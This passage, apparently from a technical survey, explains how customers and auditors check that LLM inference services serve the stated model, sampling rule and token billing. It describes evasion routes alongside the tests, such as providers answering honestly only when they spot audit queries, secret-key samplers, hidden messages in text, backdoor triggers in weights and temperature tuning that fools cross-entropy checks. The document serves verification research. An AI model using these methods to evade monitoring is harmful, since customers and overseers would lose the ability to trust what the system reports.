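| Volcengine Ark | 0.1591 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.1875 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.2950 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.5704 | 50.6% |

DeepSeek's service passed, and all six third-party services failed with a corrected p-value of 0.00035. That is the smallest value possible with 20,000 simulations and seven services, so no simulated honest audit produced a score as high as theirs. The calculation assumes that repeated requests are independent and that the reference probabilities are exact. The p-values would be too small if a service kept one customer's requests on the same machine, or if DeepSeek's own service drifted.

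The 600 calls for one service cost about a third of a cent. According to the researchers' planning figures, detecting a mean divergence of 0.1 with 90% power takes 180 calls, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 1,908.

The scores did not predict how well a service performed on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Aliyun had by far the largest divergence but passed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek, and Ark passed more.

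An average over short answers can also miss a service that is only occasionally wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore collected 20 texts of 500 tokens from each service and had DeepSeek's service score every token. They took each token's surprise, −ln p, and subtracted the average surprise that the reference distribution predicts at that position, so the result averages 0 for an honest service. DigitalOcean had the most extreme runs, although its score on the short questions was among the lowest. It also passed only 13.6% of the longest Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 28.2% for five other services. But most of its failures were timeouts, which a slow service could explain as well as an altered model could.

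*Ventor-QTest* is one of several recent methods that use very short answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) asks the model to choose among letters, numbers or colours. It samples both the hosted service and the trusted one, so it needs no log-probabilities from either, and it combines the p-values from all its questions into one verdict.

### Tests that can stop at any time

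All these tests fix the number of answers in advance. A verifier monitoring a service would prefer to check results as they arrive and stop once they are clear, but repeating an ordinary test after every answer creates many chances for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in a system that monitors language-model evaluations. A standard test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, repeated at every observation, raised an alarm in 67% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 75% on another.

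Sequential tests solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets that the service is dishonest. The verifier starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes it on each answer, at odds that would be fair if the service were honest. To bet that C's probability is 0.100 instead of 0.090, the verifier multiplies the money by 0.100/0.090 when the answer is C and by 0.900/0.910 when it is not. If the service is honest, the average factor is 0.090 × (0.100/0.090) + 0.910 × (0.900/0.910) = 1, so the verifier can't expect to gain.

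The verifier declares a failure if the money ever reaches 20. If the service is honest, the chance of this is at most 1 in 20, however long the audit lasts. If the chance were higher, a gambler could play until the money reached 20, stop there and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound is called Ville's inequality. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) gives the general rule that the verifier should reject at 1/α for a false-alarm rate of α, and notes that the verifier may choose when to stop by any rule. If C's true probability is 0.100, the money reaches 20 after about 5,100 answers on average, while the fixed test always needs 7,300.

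*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies the method to billing. Providers usually charge by the token, but the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A provider whose model produced " Morocco" as one token could report " Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three, and the customer would see the same word.

For each output, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text. The evidence E is the reported number minus this estimate, and it averages 0 if the provider is honest. The auditor's money M starts at 1 and changes with each output i according to

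Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ),

where λ sets the size of the bet. The auditor flags the provider when M exceeds 20. For one small Llama model the researchers used a λ of 0.07. If the provider adds two tokens to every output, M grows by about 14% each time and passes 20 after 23 outputs, ignoring random variation. A larger λ would speed this up, but the guarantee against false alarms requires that 1 + λE never be negative. The researchers chose λ from 400 honest outputs, which makes a violation unlikely without ruling it out.

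In simulations with three small models, the test needed fewer than about 70 outputs to catch providers that padded their token counts. For each model, it raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest provider, with up to 100 outputs per audit. An auditor can also use customers' saved bills as evidence, so a provider that stops cheating when an audit begins may still fail. Artola Velasco and colleagues did not test real providers, and their auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider of a closed model would have to supply.

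The same kind of bet can detect a substituted model from text alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports simulated audits of a service that advertises Qwen3 8B but sends 30% of requests elsewhere. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was an unrelated model. When only the temperature differed slightly, the test stopped within 200 queries less than 1% of the time. A sequential test that has not stopped is inconclusive, so the verifier cannot count it as a pass.

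### What a failed test shows

Failures have become common, rising from 11 of 31 endpoints in 2024 to all six third-party services in 2026, although the two audits covered different models and used different tests. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites two other comparisons of providers that sell the same model. One method told the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. In the other comparison, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), 10 of 34 pairs were farther apart than different models. Few services match a reference exactly, so a test with enough answers will fail most of them, and the size of a service's difference from the reference is more useful than whether it passes.

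Even a large difference can have a trivial cause. In trials by Zhu and colleagues, Hugging Face's Mistral 7B failed the MMD test every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. With the space restored, it failed in only 21% of trials. Cai and colleagues likewise found that differences in serving software can make an honest service fail.

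Tests of outputs also cannot separate a change in the model from a change in the sampling rule, since both affect the text. Outputs from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Gao and colleagues noticed that Perplexity's answers were less varied, with several continuations of one passage naming the same publisher and year. A lower temperature would reduce variety, but a different model could too, and the test statistic is compatible with either.

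A provider can fail the test without giving customers worse answers. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of a set of programming problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference weights. Groq's version also failed, and it solved 26%.

Wu and colleagues state that text alone cannot prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. DeepInfra failed their audit, but it had openly declared an 8-bit number format. The audit used DeepSeek's own service as the reference, so it shows that six other services differ from DeepSeek's but cannot show that DeepSeek serves the model it has published. For a closed model, customers must use the company's own service as the reference. They can test whether a reseller matches it, or whether it has changed since an earlier date.

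## What can no test of the outputs rule out?

Collecting more answers lets a verifier detect smaller changes, but some departures from honest sampling cannot be detected with any feasible number of answers. The clearest example is a provider that replaces its random numbers with the output of a secret formula.

### Draws that depend on a secret key

A pseudorandom function turns a secret key and an input into a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but no program without the key can tell these numbers from random ones in a reasonable time. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses such a function to build a sampler whose text only the holder of the key can recognise.

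They define undetectability through a game. A tester can query the original model and a second service, choosing each prompt in the light of earlier answers. The second service is either the original model again (Model) or the keyed sampler (Wat), and the tester outputs 1 or 0 as a verdict. The sampler is undetectable if every tester D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

|Pr[D = 1 with Model] − Pr[D = 1 with Wat]| ≤ negl(λ).

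Here λ is the length of the key in bits, polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of λ, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. Unlike most customers, the tester can query a trusted original.

The sampler writes each token as a string of bits and draws the bits one at a time. It starts each response with truly random numbers and keeps a running total of −log₂ of the probability of each bit drawn, called the empirical entropy. When the total reaches λ, the sampler stores the text so far as r. From then on it uses inverse-CDF sampling with a keyed u, computing u from the key, r and the bit's position, and outputting 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability of a 1. One draw from the restaurant distribution carries 1.2 bits of entropy on average, so with a 128-bit key the sampler would make about 107 such draws before using the key.

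The proof first replaces the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. If the opening r is new, every u after it is a fresh random number, and the response has exactly the model's distribution. The two services can therefore differ only when an opening repeats. The sampler stores an opening only once its probability is 2⁻λ or less, so the chance of repeating one of t earlier openings is at most t × 2⁻λ. With a 128-bit key and a trillion earlier responses, that chance is below 10⁻²⁶. The proof then puts the pseudorandom function back. A tester who noticed this switch could distinguish the function's outputs from random numbers, which would contradict the standard cryptographic assumption that the function relies on.

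The key holder can recompute each u and check whether the bits follow it more closely than chance would explain. This works only if the response contains enough empirical entropy, on the order of λ√L bits for a response of L bits.

A watermarking scheme can be undetectable only if it leaves low-entropy responses unmarked. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks responses with t bits of entropy or less, a tester can expose it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t. For a one-word restaurant recommendation, t is small, so a tester can detect the watermark by counting answers. Undetectability also depends on the tester having limited computing power, since they could in principle try every key. At a billion billion keys per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 trillion years.

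### Is a keyed sampler dishonest?

An undetectable sampler cannot raise restaurant C's share of the outputs from 9% to 10%, because an efficient test would detect the change. Customers get text as good as the model's own. The logits and probabilities are as stated, so the only claim in doubt is that nobody steers or selects the random numbers.

A simpler scheme by Christ and colleagues shows how directly a provider can break that claim. The software generates whole responses until the b-bit keyed hash of one is all zeros, which takes 1,024 attempts on average when b = 10. The commission-taking provider also redraws until it likes the result, but this scheme selects without regard to content. If responses have so much entropy that none ever recurs, each one appears to pass or fail independently at random, and no one without the key can detect the selection from the outputs.

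*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the method to hide any chosen message in a response, again undetectably. A provider could use this to write a customer's account number into text that the customer later publishes.

The provider is therefore dishonest in what it leaves out of the specification. If it promises fresh random numbers but uses a key, it breaks its stated rule, even though its outputs look the same as those of a provider that discloses the keyed sampler and its purpose and so follows its rule.

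### Watermarks in commercial services

SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, is the best-documented keyed sampler in commercial use. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, tournament sampling. For each new token, the software hashes the previous four tokens with a secret key to get a seed, which determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary in each of m rounds. The software draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's distribution, pairs them at random, and keeps the higher-scoring candidate of each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats the pairing with the remaining candidates, using the next round's scores, until one token is left. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which is practical because a faster equivalent calculation avoids drawing 2³⁰ candidates.

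In a one-round version of the restaurant example, the software draws two candidates. If only B scores 1, B wins whenever it is among them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.755² = 0.430. The opposite scores are equally likely under a random key:

| Scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B scores 1, A and C score 0 | 0.502 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| A and C score 1, B scores 0 | 0.828 | 0.060 | 0.112 |
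| Average | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Every pattern of scores has such an opposite, and each pair averages to the model's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion. The version they deployed extends it to whole responses, so that any complete response is as likely, averaged over keys, as it is under the model alone. To do this, the software samples without the watermark whenever a four-token window recurs within the response.

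The guarantee holds on average over keys, but a service has to keep using the same key to recognise its own text, so separate responses are not independent. If a thousand customers send the restaurant question and the key favours B, about 430 of them get B instead of 245. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of diversity between responses. Remembering windows from earlier responses would extend the guarantee, but it would also make the watermark harder to detect and require more computing. Their live trial compared user ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. This is good evidence about quality, but people rating one response at a time cannot notice that different customers' responses are correlated.

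Gemini's chatbot was using SynthID-Text by October 2024, and *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) still lists text among the media that SynthID marks. European law has since pushed other companies towards marking text. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine (OpenAI, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). Anthropic signed the related code of practice and began watermarking Claude's output worldwide in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). *Claude to watermark AI productions for Europe* (Kitson, 2026) specifies that this applies to new models.

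In October OpenAI offered a text watermark to API customers who opt in, with ChatGPT text in the EU to follow within weeks. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a 1% false-alarm rate. OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first. If a watermark changes how the service samples tokens, a specification that omits the watermark is incomplete, and an honest service may fail an audit as a result.

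### Why outsiders can detect some watermarks

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, showed that customers can detect many watermarks without the key. One common family, called red-green, uses the key and the last few tokens to select which tokens' logits to raise. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, and asked it to continue with a random word from a list of four fruits. They varied the verb and the digit and estimated how often the model chose one particular fruit. An unmarked model may choose some fruits more often than others, but how often should not depend strongly on the digit. With a red-green watermark, changing the digit shifts the frequency in the same way whatever the verb.

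A second family of watermarks draws its random numbers from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place each time. A list with 256 starting places allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt. In 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each, a model that samples as stated should produce almost no duplicates, while a model with this watermark would produce only about 251 distinct answers. The estimated cost was under $3 for the fruit test and under $0.30 for counting duplicates. The tests worked on most of the models and settings tried, although the fruit test missed two of eight settings on Qwen2 7B.

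The fruit test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. It found no sign of the watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's statement that it had deployed the watermark in the Gemini website and app. Tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro also found nothing, but all of these predate the watermarks of 2026.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because the detected schemes reuse their keyed random numbers in situations that a tester can recreate. A choice among four fruits carries at most 2 bits of entropy, and at that point the sampler of Christ and colleagues would still be using true randomness, so a tester would have nothing to detect. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) states more generally that any scheme that distorts the distribution is detectable, and names four well-known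 examples.

The theorem's sampler is not yet practical, mainly because it generates text slowly. Gloaguen and colleagues tried a compromise that applies an existing watermark only after a few high-entropy tokens. As they raised the entropy threshold, their own test for the watermark weakened faster than the key holder's detector. A provider that accepts a weaker watermark can therefore make it harder for outsiders to find, even without a full proof that it is undetectable.

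### Honest only when watched

A provider can hide a departure from the stated distribution without using cryptography. An output test measures only the answers to the verifier's own queries, so a provider can pass by answering those queries honestly. Cai and colleagues suggest that it could identify them by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmarks, by exact text or by meaning, and could return genuine log-probabilities with the answers.

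If the service recognises every audit query and answers it from the stated distribution, it fails the test no more often than an honest service, however many answers the verifier collects. If it recognises only 90% of them, the measured difference from the stated distribution falls to a tenth, and the verifier needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it.

A service can also deviate only on rare prompts. If it changes an answer's probability by Δ on a share f of queries, the overall probability changes by fΔ, and the sample needed to detect the change grows with 1/(fΔ)². Suppose the provider redraws once whenever the first answer isn't restaurant C, but only for questions about one town, which make up 1 in 10,000 restaurant questions. C's share for that town rises from 9% to 17%, which a tester can detect with 140 answers about the town. Across all restaurant questions, C's share rises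 by only 0.0008 of a percentage point, and detecting that takes about 10 billion answers.

A verifier who suspects that some town is affected can test all 10,000 separately, which takes roughly 5 million answers after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the trigger could also be a customer's account, an hour of the day or a secret phrase, and no verifier can list every possibility. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural networks, so a trigger could even be built into the weights.

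A provider does little to hide a change by applying it to fewer queries, unless those queries are rare. When Gloaguen and colleagues switched watermarks off for every second query, their tests still detected eight of nine configurations.

### Closed models have no independent reference

Customers of a closed model can compare the provider's service only with itself. If they compare its answers with earlier ones, a provider that has served a coarse copy of the model since launch will pass every time.

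Log-probabilities are a partial substitute for an independent reference. If the service reports a log-probability of −2.41 for C, a customer can check whether C appears in 9% of answers. But a coarse copy that accurately reports its own probabilities passes this check. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also withdraw such features, and several restricted an option for adjusting logits after researchers used it to reconstruct full distributions.

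### How verifiers can respond

Verifiers can make audits resemble ordinary traffic, as Zhu and colleagues did with one-off prompts from real conversations. The provider then can't recognize an audit by checking prompts against a list of known test questions, although it may still suspect a new account that sends hundreds of unrelated prompts. Disguising the audit also doesn't help verifiers detect changes in the model's behavior that occur only in response to rare triggers.

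Tests on customers' own logs are harder to evade, because the provider answers before anyone chooses which answers to test. Gao and colleagues argue that users should be able to audit the tasks they care about, and they released software for this. Public benchmarks often use short answers at temperature 0, so they check only the most likely token at each step. Logs also help the people most affected by selective dishonesty. For example, a travel agency that asks only about the targeted town needs 140 answers rather than 10 billion. It still needs reference answers for comparison, which it can generate from its saved prompts if the model is open.

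For closed models, the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could publish reference probabilities for a set of prompts. Wu and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek's resellers shows how cheaply customers could then test a service. But a dishonest provider could use the published list to identify the test prompts and answer those honestly. An auditor could avoid this by computing probabilities for prompts from customers' logs after the service has answered them. Customers would have to share their logs and trust the auditor's numbers.

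### Which claims the outputs can support

Output tests that use an independent reference can support the claims about the model and the sampling rule jointly, but not each claim separately. They apply only to prompts like those tested, and can detect only differences large enough to show up in the sample. A customer who has only the provider's own log-probabilities can test the sampling rule against them, but learns nothing about which model produced them.

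Tests of the outputs can show that someone is steering the random numbers. For example, redrawing to favour one answer changes how often that answer appears, and reusing stored answers produces too many duplicates. But passing these tests doesn't prove that nobody is steering, because a sampler with a secret key can steer the random numbers and still produce text that no feasible test can distinguish from honest samples. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence of where the random numbers came from.

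## What can a verifier check with the weights and the seed?

With the weights, the sampling rule and the seed, a verifier can work out which token an honest provider should have returned at each position. This is a much stricter check than counting how often tokens appear, because a provider with a secret key can imitate the stated distribution but cannot return the tokens that an agreed seed produces unless it uses that seed. The check is complicated by benign numerical noise, which occasionally causes an honest provider to return an unexpected token too.

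The main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), allows for noise by scoring how far each returned token is from the expected one.

### Scoring one token

The verifier runs the prompt and the finished response through the reference implementation, which gives the logits ℓ at every position. From the seed, the verifier regenerates the Gumbel noise g for every token in the vocabulary. Let t̂ be the token with the highest total of logit and noise in this calculation, and t* the token that the provider returned. At temperature T, the score is

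δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*]).

In the restaurant example, the logits for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the earlier draw gave totals of 1.814, 2.500 and 0.367, so the verifier expects B. The score is 0 if the provider returned B, 0.686 if it returned A, and 2.133 if it returned C.

Honest mismatches get low scores because they occur only when two totals almost tie. Suppose no logit differs by more than ε between the provider's run and the verifier's. In the provider's run, the total for t* was at least as high as the total for t̂. The verifier's logits can raise the total for t̂ by at most ε and lower the total for t* by at most ε, so an honest token scores at most 2ε. In the earlier noise example, only A's logit changes, from 2 to 1.999, so a mismatch scores at most 0.001.

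The coarse copy of the model, which gives A a logit of 1.6, can produce much larger gaps. It still returns B on the draw above and scores 0. But if the three values of u are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.50, the reference totals are 2.514, 2.246 and 0.367, and the verifier expects A. The coarse copy's total for A is 2.114, so it returns B and scores about 0.27. With shared noise, the copy returns the wrong restaurant in 9.4% of draws, equal to the drop in A's probability from 0.665 to 0.571. A verifier has a 90% chance of seeing at least one mismatch within 24 draws. Counting answers without the seed took about 225 draws.

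Top-k and top-p need special treatment. If the verifier's filter removes the token that the provider returned, the score is infinite. This can happen honestly when a token lies right at the cutoff. The verifier therefore clips every score at a maximum, Δmax, so that a few outliers do not dominate the average:

score = min(δ, Δmax).

Karvonen and colleagues set the maximum at a high percentile of honest scores. Choosing the percentile well could cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for quantization, but rare bugs needed the 99.999th.

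### Why one pass is enough

A provider generates a response one token at a time, and at each step the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. The verifier already has the whole response, so it can process all positions together in one pass, called prefill. Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation in practice. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) put the advantage at up to 100 times in *TOPLOC*, a paper on fingerprinting a model's internal values. The lower figure is the safer estimate for a busy service, which already uses each reading of the weights to serve many customers.

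Replay also lets the verifier score a mismatch and then continue from the provider's token, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. *LLM-42* reports that runs with the same preceding text mostly produce the same next token.

*MarginGate* (2026) supports both parts of this approach with measurements on five models. Until a token differed, numerical differences in the model's stored intermediate values did not grow measurably with the length of the text. When tokens did differ, the new ones were mostly among the leading candidates. Numerical noise from an honest host therefore tends to swap close candidates, which a score based on gaps tolerates.

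### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. For each configuration, they generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts from a public set of conversations, or about a million tokens at most.

The reference ran in vLLM on one H200 GPU, with 16-bit numbers, a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. The honest variants changed the GPU to an older A100, split the model across four GPUs, or used Hugging Face's software. Four misconfigured versions each changed one thing:

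- 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones
- an 8-bit KV cache, the store of intermediate values that lets a model avoid reprocessing earlier text
- a temperature of 1.1
- a different seed

The researchers also simulated a bug that, in 1% of draws, ignored the logits and picked evenly among the top 2 or top 32 tokens. The table gives the share of tokens that matched the verifier's expected token.

| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
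|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, vLLM | 99% | 99% | 97–100% |
| Honest, Hugging Face | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Two-token bug | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The paper's headline figure is that over 98% of tokens match, although some honest runs of the largest model fall below that. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because many are nearly certain given the preceding text. A single match is therefore little evidence that the provider sampled honestly, and the verifier has to average scores over many tokens.

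To measure detection, the researchers drew random batches of tokens from each run and compared their average scores. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a batch from a misconfigured provider scores higher than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stricter version considers only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest vLLM runs on mixed hardware, the strict values were:

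| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

According to the paper's abstract, Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. That figure is the ordinary AUC; under the stricter measure, detection becomes near-perfect somewhere between 300 and 1,000 tokens. For the two smaller models, detecting a wrong seed or 4-bit weights took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

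The wrong-seed column applies to secret watermarks. A keyed sampler that ignores the agreed seed would look like a provider with the wrong seed, so a verifier could detect it from about 100 tokens. No feasible test could detect it from the text alone.

A real verifier would probably do somewhat worse than the experiment's numbers, for two reasons. The researchers trained a separate detector on examples of each fault, but a real verifier doesn't know in advance which fault to look for. They also built each batch from tokens scattered across many responses, so a verdict on 5,000 tokens applies to a provider's traffic as a whole and is little evidence about any single answer. If a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, responses from the stated model dilute the evidence in the batch.

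### Small faults on mixed hardware

Token-DiFR failed to detect the temperature of 1.1 and the two-token bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from different GPUs. It missed the temperature change because 99% of tokens still matched, more than the 97% from an honest provider using an A100. Raising the temperature to 1.1 multiplies all the noise by 1.1, which seldom changes the winner. In the restaurant example, the totals become 1.795, 2.650 and 0.403, so B still wins.

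When the verifier used the same GPU type, the same split across GPUs and the same software as the provider, honest runs matched about 99.9% of the time. The verifier could then detect both faults within a few thousand tokens.

The other repair changes how the verifier combines the scores. Karvonen and colleagues set every score to zero except those above the 99.99th percentile of honest scores, then averaged the result. With 10,000 tokens, this perfectly separated runs with the two-token bug from honest runs, even on mixed hardware. It probably works because the bug often picks a second-ranked token that top-p should have removed. In the buggy run, about 31 tokens in 10,000 fell outside the verifier's filters, compared with at most 12 in the honest vLLM runs. At temperature 1.1, the count was 40, so the same scoring might catch that fault too, but the researchers demonstrated it only for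 the bug.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face runs scored about as high as those with the 8-bit cache, so it is hard to accept the first as honest and object to the second. Statistics cannot settle how much deviation to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results. They suggest that a verifier could pick one reference and use a deliberate small change, such as an 8-bit cache, as the limit of what it will tolerate.

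### Without the seed, a provider can tune the temperature

A verifier with the weights but no seed can still calculate the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the returned tokens, where p is each token's reference probability. An honest restaurant service averages 0.832. The coarse copy picks B and C too often and averages 0.952, so a verifier with enough answers will notice the difference.

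The provider can hide the difference by lowering the temperature. At about 0.725, the coarse copy recommends A, B and C with probabilities of 0.646, 0.282 and 0.071, and its average is again 0.832. The distribution is still wrong, but the cross-entropy reduces it to one number, which the provider can correct with one setting. A shared seed lets the verifier detect this, because the tuned copy still returns the wrong restaurant in about 5% of draws.

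Karvonen and colleagues tried this attack on Llama 3.1 8B, using 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.89. Detectors based on cross-entropy did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained accurate. The temperature adjustment overcorrected, giving the provider an average cross-entropy of 0.46, against about 0.50 for honest runs. The provider escaped the cross-entropy detectors because they flag only high values. A two-sided test might have caught it, although a provider could also tune the temperature more carefully.

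Cross-entropy remains useful when nobody is trying to evade it. It detected the temperature of 1.1 that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware. For some faults, including quantization, it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR. It also varies with the content of the text, since a list of consecutive numbers is more predictable than a list of random ones even when the provider samples both correctly.

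### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Two slightly different models usually produce the same token at a given position, so comparing tokens can miss small differences between models. Their activations, the internal numbers from which each model computes its logits, differ at every position. Comparing the activation fingerprints described earlier is therefore a more sensitive test.

TOPLOC uses the output of the last layer before the logits. For 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, that output is 131,072 numbers, or 262 kilobytes. Ong and colleagues keep only the 128 largest, since rounding disturbs large values least. They fit a polynomial through the 128 pairs of position and value so that they don't have to store the positions. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and the whole record takes 258 bytes.

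The verifier finds the 128 largest values in its own run, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with those values. Each floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit runs, the check fails if more than 90 exponents differ, or if the mantissas' mean difference exceeds 10 or their median difference exceeds 8.

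In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC distinguished four models without error and raised no false alarms across different GPUs and attention kernels. It also detected three hidden prompts, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. TOPLOC is weaker at detecting quantization. In preliminary experiments, the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs was small, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails on such minor changes.

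An alternative, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed versions of the provider's and verifier's activations. Both use a shared random seed to construct the same projection P, a matrix that turns thousands of activations into a few numbers. The provider saves f = Pa, where a is its list of activations, and the verifier calculates f̂ = Pâ from its own list, â. The score is the distance between the two results, ‖f − f̂‖. This works because random projections roughly preserve distances, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

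On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to identify 4-bit weights perfectly under the strict measure, and 16 tokens gave a score of 0.998 for the 8-bit cache. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. The projection seed is unrelated to the sampling draws, so the provider does not have to reveal how it samples.

For the same reason, activation fingerprints cannot check the sampling. With 16 tokens, Activation-DiFR's strict score was 0.506 for the wrong seed and 0.507 for temperature 1.1, both close to guessing. Both methods show only that the stated model can process the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could pass by writing the answer with a small model and running the large one over it once.

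Karvonen and colleagues reply that a cheating provider must still run the correct model, so it saves no money. This is only partly true, because running a model over existing text costs less than generating that text. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, and running the large model once over the finished text costs a quarter as much as generating it. The provider then spends 35% of what honest generation would cost and still has valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR would catch this substitution, because the small model's tokens would often differ from those the large model would produce with the same seed. Using both methods gives a sensitive check of the model and a separate check of how the tokens were drawn.

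### What the verifier has to know

Any replay by an outsider requires open weights and the full prompt, including any hidden part. Token-DiFR also requires the exact sampling procedure. vLLM's sampling code is public and a few dozen lines long. A provider with its own sampler would have to share the code, and the verifier would have to write a matching check. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt one standard procedure, or at least offer it as an option.

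The score depends on the sampling procedure. For inverse-CDF sampling, the verifier treats u as normally distributed around its computed value and calculates the probability that it falls in the returned token's interval. Suppose u is 0.6650 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the boundary between A and B is at 0.6652. B then has a likelihood of about 42%, so noise could plausibly have produced it. C's interval starts at 0.910, which makes C practically impossible. For more complicated samplers, the verifier can add small random errors to the logits, repeat the draw 1,000 times and count how often the returned token comes up.

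For speculative decoding, the provider would also have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token that follows when the large model accepts every draft. The verifier would then run both the draft model and the large model over the text. Karvonen and colleagues outlined this method but did not test it.

If the provider logs all of this, the verifier can check a request long after the provider answered it. Karvonen and colleagues call this retroactive verification. It prevents the provider from behaving well only during an audit, as long as the provider committed to its answer before learning which requests the verifier would choose.

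### How much room the tolerance leaves

Any tolerance for noise gives a dishonest provider a little freedom. Suppose a verifier ignores gaps below 0.1, and the provider returns restaurant C whenever C's total is within 0.1 of the highest. This is equivalent to adding 0.1 to C's logit, which raises C's share from 9.0% to 9.9%. The average score rises by only about 0.0004, which is easy to miss among the mismatches an honest provider produces. The provider could also send hidden messages by choosing which token to return whenever two nearly tie.

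Exact replay would remove this freedom. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that records the seed and sampling settings in a receipt for each response. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, the logits and tokens matched bit for bit. On an A100 the logits differed by about one part in ten million, so the system assigns each response to verifiers with the same type of GPU.

Cankaya shows that a verifier may not even need identical hardware, because software that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly reproduced the GPUs' results. The verifier could then reject any mismatch, but only if the provider discloses its settings and batch sizes. Where providers disclose less, scoring by gaps is more practical.

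### Checks at temperature zero

At temperature 0 there is no noise to regenerate, so the verifier needs no seed. It runs the response through the reference implementation and checks whether each token had the highest logit. Anyone can do this for an open model without the provider's help.

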